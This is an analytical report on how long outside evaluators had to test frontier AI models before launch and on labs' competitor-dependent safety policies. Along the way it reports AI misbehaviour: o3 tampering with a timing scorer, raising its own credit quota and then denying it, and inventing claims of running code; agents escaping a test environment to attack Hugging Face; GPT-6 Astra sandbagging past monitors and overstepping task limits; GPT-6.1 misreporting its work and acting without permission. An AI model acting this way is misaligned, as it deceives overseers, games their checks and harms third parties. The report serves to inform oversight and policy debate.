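OpenAI released o3 and the smaller o4-mini, along with their system card, on 16 April, five days after the article appeared. OpenAI (2025) reports in the card that METR's work on the two models "spanned 15 days", the most exact figure available for any outside evaluation of o3. This is longer than the "days" reported by the Financial Times, but both accounts can be true because the newspaper's sources may have belonged to other groups or to OpenAI's own staff. Fifteen calendar days contain 10 or 11 working days, about half of the 20 that Charnock and colleagues cite from the EU's later Code of Practice.

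TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's statement that it did the evaluation "in a relatively short time" and used only "simple agent scaffolds". METR expected that more effort at elicitation could bring higher scores. As with o1-preview, its results were therefore a lower bound on what the model could do.

Those results were already higher than METR had projected from earlier trends. It estimated a 50% time horizon of about an hour and a half for o3. It also caught the model cheating in roughly 1% of all attempts. In one task, o3 was supposed to make code run faster, but it tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by replacing the timing function so that the code appeared to finish almost instantly. METR did not think o3 posed significant catastrophic risks, but it warned that tests on a fully trained model can support only limited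 assurances.

The system card also partly supports the complaint about checkpoints. METR evaluated earlier checkpoints of both models, although OpenAI says it gave its outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. OpenAI had told the Financial Times that the checkpoints were almost identical to the released models. If so, the difference mattered little, but outsiders couldn't check this. In another exercise, red-teamers looking for problems with images tested several checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini over time. OpenAI combined the results, so a reader can't tell whether the last version was safer than the first.

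Other outside testers also had access. The British institute tested for cyber, chemical, biological and autonomy risks and looked at an early version of the safeguards, and its American counterpart tested for cyber and biological risks. Apollo Research found that o3 would sometimes deceive the people it worked for. In one test, the model had a quota of 100 computing credits and an instruction not to change it. It raised the quota to 500, then denied exceeding the limit when an administrator asked. Apollo thought the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe this way but could do smaller harm if nobody monitored it.

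OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither model reached the High threshold in any category. It judged them under a new version of the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI had published only days before. The new version also lets the company adjust its safeguards in response to rivals. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, was uneasy about the timing. He believed OpenAI had not rewritten the rules to let o3 through, but noted that he would have no way of knowing if it had. He called the testing time clearly inadequate, though he credited OpenAI with publishing a detailed system card on time.

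### The flaws OpenAI knew about

Nobody has shown that testers missed a serious harm from o3 because they ran out of time. The model's best-known fault after release was making things up, which OpenAI had already measured. On a set of questions about real people, o3 gave false answers 33% of the time, compared with 16% for its predecessor o1. OpenAI said that o3 made more claims overall, and therefore more correct and more false ones, but that more research was needed to understand the cause.

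Transluce, a research group that studies AI behaviour, had found a related problem in a pre-release version of o3. The group generated more than 1,000 conversations and searched them for odd behaviour. In 71 of them, o3 claimed to have run code on its own laptop, though it had none. When asked for a random prime number, the model gave a number divisible by 3, then attributed the mistake to a typing error and a clipboard glitch. Mowshowitz quotes one user's speculation that OpenAI rushed o3's release in response to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

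In this case, testing found the fault, but OpenAI had neither an explanation nor a fix at launch. A longer testing period might have allowed time for both, or it might have produced another month of puzzling results. We can't tell which from the public record, but the record does show that a developer can release a model with a known fault that it doesn't yet understand. Counting only the dangers that testers missed would leave out this risk of a short schedule.

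### How long later evaluators had

After GPT-4o, Held said that OpenAI had committed to allowing more time for its tests in future. Outsiders can check this most easily by looking at how long OpenAI's partners had for testing. METR says it received a checkpoint of GPT-4.5 about a week before the model's release in February 2025, so the commitment had little visible effect in the first year, though the testing periods then grew.

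| Model | Outside evaluator | Published time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | About 10 days |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | About a week |
| o3 (April 2025) | METR | 15 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 19 biology specialists | 10 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | FAR.AI | 1 week |
| GPT-5.6 (June and July 2026) | Private testing companies | 23 days before the limited preview, 36 before general release |

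The rows aren't strictly comparable because some give the time between first access and release, while others give how long the work lasted. They also don't show how long OpenAI's own staff had for testing, and the complaints about GPT-4o came mainly from those staff.

The figures for GPT-5 come from its system card. The biology specialists spent about 380 hours looking for jailbreaks and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. Only three of the reports contained information that OpenAI considered useful for making a weapon, and it says its monitoring system would have blocked all three. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, spent 80 hours attacking the safeguards. It found several partial weaknesses but no complete jailbreak that preserved the quality of the model's answers. FAR.AI's week of testing was long enough to find these weaknesses, but OpenAI released GPT-5 before it had finished fixing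 them. OpenAI wrote that it was working on some of them and would strengthen the system after deployment.

For its evaluation of GPT-5, OpenAI gave METR an extra week, all the key background information it asked for, and some access to the model's reasoning. METR said the background information gave it much higher confidence than in its earlier pre-deployment evaluations. It also said that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to act would have been before it received access, because the risks it studies can begin before public release.

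With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, METR tried to depend less on the exact number of days it had before launch. It tested the model, but also estimated what OpenAI's models might be able to do over the following six months if the trend held. Its pessimistic estimate was a time horizon of about 13 hours by April 2026, which it considered too short to pose the dangers it was studying. However, METR relied on several assurances from OpenAI that it did not verify independently, including that nobody had trained the model to hide its reasoning.

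That evaluation also bears on METR's complaint about simple scaffolds. METR tried GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with OpenAI's own coding scaffold and another alternative, and both seemed to do worse than METR's standard one, although METR lacked an exact comparison. More elaborate tools don't always reveal more ability. But this doesn't show that METR had fully measured o3's abilities, since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a later model and METR's scaffold may have improved in the meantime.

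In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR lists the versions and information it received but does not say how long it had access. OpenAI says it spent "multiple weeks" attacking and hardening the system itself. UK AISI and Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI paused some of that model's training for two weeks after a security incident. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, the model sometimes went beyond the limits of a task even when UK AISI made them explicit, including by carrying out simulated attacks on software suppliers. UK AISI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

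METR's list of public evaluation reports, which runs to the autumn of 2026, has no entry for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra. It includes the year's second risk assessment exercise, which ran from August to October. METR had begun to spend months at a time examining how companies develop and use their models internally, and this work does not have to finish by a launch date.

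## Other launches: missing safety reports and delayed releases

GPT-4o and o3 came from one company, and their testing became public knowledge because insiders complained, so the two launches can't show how common short testing is. Evidence from other launches is mixed. In 2025, Google and xAI released leading models before publishing any account of their testing. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI held back powerful models, and OpenAI gave up on releasing one of them.

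### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It advertised the model as its most capable yet, which makes it hard to argue that the launch was too minor to need one. According to Fortune (2025), critics said Google had broken promises it made at a White House meeting in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Transformer quotes the 2024 promise, in which Google committed to reporting its models' capabilities and limitations and being open about how it assessed their risks.

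Google published the card on 16 April, 22 days after the launch and on the same day that OpenAI released o3. Google promised in the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) to publish a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences". Dataconomy (2025) reported that the card did not mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework, the policy it had introduced a year earlier for identifying severe risks. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said the card contained so little and came so late that nobody could check whether Google was keeping its commitments. Thomas Woodside, another critic, pointed out that Google had last published results of dangerous-capability tests in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February.

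Google also said it would publish a full report only once per model family. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, worried that this would leave out versions Google later adapted for work such as coding or cybersecurity. As Fortune reported, he warned that an adapted model can behave very differently from the one it is based on.

In August 2025, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the late report. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company was keeping its public commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through "rigorous safety checks" by UK AISI and other outside testers. The spokesperson did not say how long the outside testers had or which version they saw.

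Other companies also published little safety information that spring. Meta's card for its Llama 4 model was about as short as Google's and drew similar criticism. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card. Its spokesperson explained that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" (TechCrunch, reprinted in AllSides, 2025). By that reasoning, each developer decides which of its launches need a report.

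### Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, also without a system card, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Researchers at rival companies objected publicly. In Storyboard18's *OpenAI and Anthropic warn*, Boaz Barak of OpenAI complained that xAI had published no documentation of its safety testing, though he admitted he was reluctant to criticise a competitor.

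Samuel Marks of Anthropic went further, saying that Google and OpenAI had problems too but "at least do something, anything" to assess safety before release and write it down, whereas xAI did not. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that it was "false" to say the company had done no tests for dangerous capabilities. Futurism, which reported the exchange, concluded that outsiders couldn't tell who was right.

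In *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails*, a user reports getting past the released model's safeguards with very simple prompts, and infers that xAI did little meaningful red-teaming and may have put speed first. The report is stronger evidence of weak safeguards than of rushed testing. If simple prompts work, the safeguards are weak, and a tester would have discovered this within an hour. But xAI may have known about the weakness and released the model anyway, in which case more testing time would have made no difference.

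xAI published a risk management framework and its first model card in August, about six weeks after the launch. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticises the company's chosen test for misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. xAI would accept a model for release if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark for whether models lie under pressure. The critic argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. If that is right, xAI could have run the test for months without learning much about the danger.

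### What a missing report can show

A developer may publish a safety report late because its lawyers are still reviewing the text, because it regards the launch as a preview, because it doesn't want to give rivals the results, or because it tested thoroughly and dislikes what it found. Testers complained that OpenAI rushed the testing of both GPT-4o, whose system card came out late, and o3, whose card came out on time, so a report's timing is only loosely connected to whether testing was rushed.

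A missing report may be only weak evidence that testing was hurried. As a hypothetical example, suppose that developers hurry testing for half of all launches, and that they publish the report late or never after 60% of those launches and 40% of the others. A missing report would then raise the probability of hurried testing from 50% to 60%. For that probability to reach 90%, developers would have to be nine times as likely to delay or withhold a report after hurried testing as after careful testing, and neither Google's case nor xAI's suggests a link that strong.

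A company that doesn't publish a safety report can shorten its testing with fewer consequences, because outsiders can't tell which tests it ran. Transformer complained that outsiders had no idea whether Google had done any safety evaluations of Gemini.

By 2026, there were also disputes over launches whose safety reports came out on time. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, but within about a day it began changing benchmark figures in the launch announcement, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026). The changes suggest that OpenAI hurried the announcement, but they don't show that it hurried the testing.

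### Anthropic holds back Mythos

Some developers have also delayed launches. In July 2025, three months after releasing o3, OpenAI postponed another model for the second time, a week before it was due out. Sam Altman said the company needed more time for safety checks, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*. OpenAI had more reason for caution than usual because it planned to give away the model's weights, and it can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

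On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, but it published a 244-page safety report, called a model card. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published one for a model it wasn't selling. Grok 4, by contrast, was released to the public without a safety report.

Anthropic said it restricted access to Mythos because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) recounts that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and he calls the restriction necessary. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone immediately, attackers could have used it to find the same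 flaws before anyone had fixed them.

The first users belonged to Project Glasswing, which, according to WaveSpeed, included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic said it didn't plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but wanted customers to eventually be able to use models of that class safely.

Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, with safeguards against hacking and against questions about sensitive biology. Organisations that already had Mythos Preview got Mythos 5, for which Anthropic lifted some of the safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out how quickly the company had moved from considering all existing safeguards inadequate to selling a public version. Either the safeguards had improved a great deal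 in that time or Anthropic had been very cautious in April.

The nine-week delay gave software companies time to fix flaws and gave Anthropic time to build safeguards. Both are good reasons to wait, but neither shows how deeply Anthropic had tested Mythos. Anthropic doesn't seem to have needed the delay to find out what the model could do, because its staff had already been using it for weeks and the company published its test results on the first day.

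InfoQ (2026) describes a Reddit discussion about whether Anthropic's warnings were marketing, in which users recalled that OpenAI had once withheld GPT-2 over safety concerns. Calling a model too dangerous to sell can help advertise it, but this would have been expensive marketing, because Anthropic gave up nine weeks of general sales of its best model. Outsiders could also read the evidence in the card for themselves.

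### The Hugging Face incident and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's delay began with an accident in the summer of 2026, when a group of its AI agents broke out of their testing environment during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra, OpenAI's next major model, was not involved. But on 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before.

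OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) and *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026). It paused several kinds of work for different lengths of time. Some of the paused work was reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

| Work that OpenAI paused | How long |
|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | From just after the incident; OpenAI soon restored a limited way to run code and reviewed the rest case by case |
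| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Astra work that didn't meet the new security rules | From 7 August, with many tasks still on hold on 18 August |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on 1 September |

The run that resumed on 28 August was for future versions of Astra, so pausing it did not give more time to test the version OpenAI was about to release. Much of the other work was engineering. OpenAI cut risky tasks off from the internet, encrypted its checkpoints and began monitoring Astra whenever it was used with tools. It estimated that monitored activity took about 20% more computing power.

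OpenAI also tested Astra during these weeks. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did well on that too, and used two previously unreported flaws. In assessments led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

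Other tests covered the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also turned the hardest ExploitGym tasks into a trap to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI built this new test in response to a specific failure, and a developer working to a fixed launch date would have had trouble fitting it in.

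OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. It gave access to a limited set of organisations first and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A small group of testers got access to the most advanced cyber abilities first. OpenAI hasn't said when it originally meant to launch the model, so the 27 days don't measure the delay.

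The extra weeks left important questions open. OpenAI said in its launch-day *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When researchers told the model to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. Transformer quoted an OpenAI employee who works on monitoring and was "very worried" that Astra was already doing this on safety tasks it disliked. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added to the system card that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. During the delay, UK AISI, one of OpenAI's main outside evaluators, could also do less than usual because it had paused its highest-risk cyber tests.

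Longer tests before release might not have caught the kind of behaviour that worried OpenAI that summer. In July it had paused internal use of another model, built for long tasks, because staff saw it misbehave in ways that existing tests had missed. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reports that the company found the problem by monitoring the model while staff used it.

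### OpenAI drops GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, 25 days after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report, the new model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks without help but less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more prone to continue without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

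OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1, which was days or weeks away, after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. This is the best evidence that pre-release testing has not become a formality. In Astra's case, an accident and alarming cyber results came first. Beaumont (2026) called the GPT-6.1 decision a delay in the Associated Press story *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, but Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*, and Zeff reported that OpenAI would not release the model. The company planned to work on the safety of later models instead.

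OpenAI also gave up less by cancelling than it seems, because it already had GPT-6 Astra on sale and customers could keep using a model that was nearly as capable and better behaved. The GPT-4o team had a similar fallback in 2024. A company that had only its next model to compete with a rival would find it harder to cancel.

Academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *Expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Fazl Barez of Oxford said that such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process and called for independent oversight. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's noted that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Without more information, it is also impossible to say how long or how thoroughly OpenAI tested it.

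### Why developers delayed some launches

These delays are evidence against the claim that competition has weakened safety testing uniformly. OpenAI gave some testers only days to evaluate o3, postponed another model on safety grounds three months later, and cancelled a launch the following year. Anyone who explains OpenAI's decisions by competitive pressure has to account for all three.

The most obvious difference is that developers had usually identified a specific danger in the models they delayed. Mythos could find serious flaws in widely used software, Astra could break into well-protected systems, and GPT-6.1 misled its users. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, had expected GPT-4o to pass its safety tests, and it did.

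However, this comparison is partly circular, because a developer can delay a launch over a danger only if it has found one. If a short test misses a flaw, the launch goes ahead and the model looks safe. Even a quick test would probably have revealed the abilities of Mythos and Astra, so their delays show that developers will act on obvious dangers but are much weaker evidence of how they handle subtle ones. The GPT-6.1 decision is more reassuring, since OpenAI acted on a change in the model's honesty and caution that a hurried team might have overlooked or explained away.

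A lead over rivals might also make it easier for a company to delay a release. That fits Anthropic in April 2026, when Mythos scored 97.6% on problems from the US mathematical olympiad and Anthropic's previous best model scored 42.3%. It fits OpenAI less well, because OpenAI slowed down while facing a strong rival. Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 on 1 September, while Astra was still unreleased, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative. Google claimed a clear lead with Gemini 2.5 Pro but still published the model card three weeks late.

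Developers can also lose less revenue from a delayed release by selling to some customers first. OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026), and the companies that most want to buy it are also the ones a cautious developer would give early access. Selling early works well for cyber abilities because defenders can use them too. A developer worried about a model's knowledge of biological weapons, or about its honesty, has no similar group of eager early customers.

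The threat of liability was greater in the Astra case than in the hurried launches. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that after the Hugging Face incident, 15 US state attorneys general ordered OpenAI to preserve evidence, including any notes its agents had left for later versions of themselves. The incident had a known victim, and OpenAI could expect questions about whatever it released next. GPT-4o had no known victim when it launched, and the first of the lawsuits discussed earlier came 15 months later. A developer that hurries a test may therefore face no legal consequences until long after the launch. But the evidence order doesn't prove that fear of liability caused the August pause, because the security reasons OpenAI gave would have been enough on their own.

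Government attention had the clearest effect on GPT-5.6. In June 2026 the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit the launch to approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed, but wrote on its blog that it didn't want such a process to become the "long-term default" (Fortune, 2026). Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" before the general release, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

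Officials were also watching by the time of the later delays. A US order on frontier models followed Mythos, members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, and OpenAI announced its GPT-6.1 decision a day before AI executives met President Trump. The effect of this attention is hard to separate from that of the danger itself, since officials became interested largely because the models could break into computer systems. British lawmakers' anger over Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, came five months after the launch, too late to delay it.

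In an essay published days after the Astra launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place across the industry. He also wanted outside auditors and governments to enforce companies' safety frameworks, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). Yet he thought the need for smarter models to build defences was a strong argument for continuing to train them quickly.

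## Safety policies that depend on what rivals do

Competition affects written safety policies as well as launch dates. OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted rules that allow them to change their own requirements in response to a rival's conduct. Most of these rules concern safeguards and pauses, and few address the length or depth of testing.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". A rival's release of a better model does not trigger the clause unless that model is also high-risk and lacks comparable safeguards.

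OpenAI set itself four conditions for making such an adjustment. It must rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Under the framework's usual procedure, the Safety Advisory Group would make a recommendation and the company's leadership would decide.

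Suppose a rival released a model that could help a novice make a known pathogen, with almost no protection against jailbreaks, and OpenAI had a similar model behind strong filters. OpenAI could argue that attackers would simply use the rival's model, so loosening its own filters would add little danger. It could then release its model with weaker filters than the framework would otherwise require, as long as it disclosed the change. OpenAI could easily remain more protective than the rival, but the condition on overall risk would be harder to meet, and OpenAI would be relying on its own estimate of that risk.

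Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared. OpenAI does not appear to have used it, and any use should be visible because the company must acknowledge an adjustment. OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 framework when it judged in September 2026 that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about its legal duties, leaves the Preparedness Framework in place. But OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August and may remove the clause.

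### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its original policy, Anthropic could envisage substantially loosening its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Otherwise, the company wrote in a passage quoted by PC Gamer, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outran its ability to follow its safety procedures. GovAI explains that the promise covered deployment as well as development.

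Anthropic withdrew that promise on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

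Anthropic's plans differ most from its recommendations to developers for models that can automate AI research. It plans to keep logs of all critical AI development, use AI to search them for threats, and pursue ambitious security research. It recommends that developers go further and make a strong argument that even users backed by the most powerful states could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe, but it has not promised that level of safety itself.

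In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the rewrite, considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. Mowshowitz asks how far Anthropic broke promises by abandoning those commitments. Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer stops and careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise in anticipation of a problem.

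Some promises to delay remain in an appendix about competitors. In these promises, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay development and release until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
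| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for safety | To match or exceed those competitors' protections for its own highly capable models, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
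| Competitors are close, and at least one is careless or secretive | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from the other three and describes the situation in which competitive pressure would be strongest. Anthropic can still choose to stop. In April 2026, after readers questioned the new wording, it added a statement that it remained free to pause in any circumstances.

### Whether Anthropic's promises now apply

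A model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it helps double the pace of AI progress by automating research. In Anthropic's example, effective computing power grows ninefold in a normal year and would grow 81-fold in a year at double the pace.

Anthropic decides for itself whether it has reached this point. On 10 November 2026, it stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant or when it expected them.

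The judgement can be very close. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner recounts that METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just under the required 2, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

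The promise in the table's first row probably doesn't apply, even if a highly capable model is imminent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The promise in the second row requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so a single secretive company could prevent it from taking effect. Anthropic does not appear to have declared that any of these situations exists, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell.

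If Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar dangers, it must explain the decision in a risk report. When it considers the industry-wide risk high, it must compare its models and protections with those of competitors and describe how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve these reports. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must also approve the report.

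Anthropic may redact the public version of the report but must disclose that it has done so. If the redactions prevent readers from judging the risk of a highly capable model, at least one outside reviewer must see the fuller report. The reviewer gets the report within a week of the board receiving it and has 30 days to comment, so the board may approve it before the reviewer comments.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

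Google DeepMind went further than OpenAI in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, so it could decline to adopt them even if no rival had released anything dangerous. According to Semafor, its chief executive, like Anthropic's, suggested in early 2026 that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

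Meta's 2025 framework also depended on rivals, though less obviously. Its highest risk level covered models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic outcome. If a competitor's model already made the same outcome possible, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable it. Both companies may have changed these passages since, and neither appears to have announced a launch that relied on them. By contrast, xAI's rule for honesty was a score on the MASK benchmark that did not depend on what rivals did.

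### A lower bar or a shorter test

These clauses mostly change the standard a model has to meet, not how thoroughly it is tested. OpenAI could test a model for three days or two months whether or not it used its adjustment clause. Weaker requirements might save some time, since engineers would have fewer safeguards to build and testers would have fewer to attack. But OpenAI would have to investigate the rival's model before making the adjustment.

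The part of OpenAI's framework that affects testing is the move towards automated tests, which applies no matter how careful its rivals are. According to AINews, OpenAI made the change because its updates were becoming more frequent and relying less on major new training runs. Competition matters here only insofar as it leads OpenAI to release models more often.

In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between rounds of tests from three months to six. It had concluded that the three-month interval, set in its first policy, pushed teams towards frequent tests at the expense of comprehensive ones. It had finished one round three days late because staff were improving how they elicited the model's capabilities. It had also found that some tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.

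The same revision removed some specific testing standards. One had set elicitation effort at 1% of computing power. Anthropic replaced it with a general requirement to match the effort it expected from attackers. That may be a better goal, since attackers don't work to a fixed budget, but outsiders will find it harder to check.

Anthropic now publishes its risk reports every three to six months instead of with each model, which makes them less dependent on launch dates. A public model that is significantly more capable than its predecessors still needs its own published analysis. The policy sets no minimum testing window, so Anthropic could comply while giving outside evaluators only a week.

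### The case against pausing alone

Developers who oppose pausing alone argue that the danger to the public depends on the whole industry, especially its least careful members. If one careful company stops, the others keep going, and it loses both its access to the newest models for safety research and its influence over competitors and lawmakers. Anthropic warns that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". OpenAI has also argued that a company holding back on its own can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

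In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei adds that a leading company can get others to raise their safety standards. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz replies that by racing to build superintelligence, Anthropic also induces its rivals to race. He notes that Amodei admits a company can influence others without being in first place, which makes staying at the frontier less essential to the strategy.

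Critics also worry that if every company ties its safety standards to its rivals', the standards will fall together. Suppose two companies have both weakened their protections against misuse. If either restores them alone, attackers can switch to the other's model, so each can truthfully say that its own weak protections add little risk. The public would be much safer if both restored them, but neither company's analysis gives it a reason to go first.

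This reasoning works less well for accidents. If two companies each run an independent 1% risk of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one loses control is almost 2%. The second company nearly doubles the danger, so the first company's recklessness doesn't excuse it. Rules that allow comparisons with rivals should therefore treat misuse and loss of control differently, but neither OpenAI's clause nor Anthropic's appendix does.

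The length of the pause matters too. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" given how close the companies are. It would use up about half of a three-month lead. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). OpenAI says it paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models, to its competitive disadvantage.

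Companies can evidently pause for some weeks without giving up the race. The argument against pausing alone is much stronger against an open-ended halt than against giving outside evaluators four weeks instead of one. Three extra weeks at every launch would reduce sales, but the company could keep training its next model in the meantime.

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that shared rules would solve the problem. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed "a global coordination mechanism" for slowing AI. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). OpenAI's proposal would require developers to show that their safeguards work before passing agreed limits, starting with how well people can monitor a model, but it does not specify the first limit.

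### Rival companies and rival countries

OpenAI's clause refers to "another frontier AI developer" and Anthropic's appendix to "competitors". Neither term singles out a country, though a Chinese company could fall under both. When Anthropic's policy mentions states, it describes them as possible thieves of the company's models or as regulators. It also urges countries to harmonise their rules to avoid "a race to the bottom".

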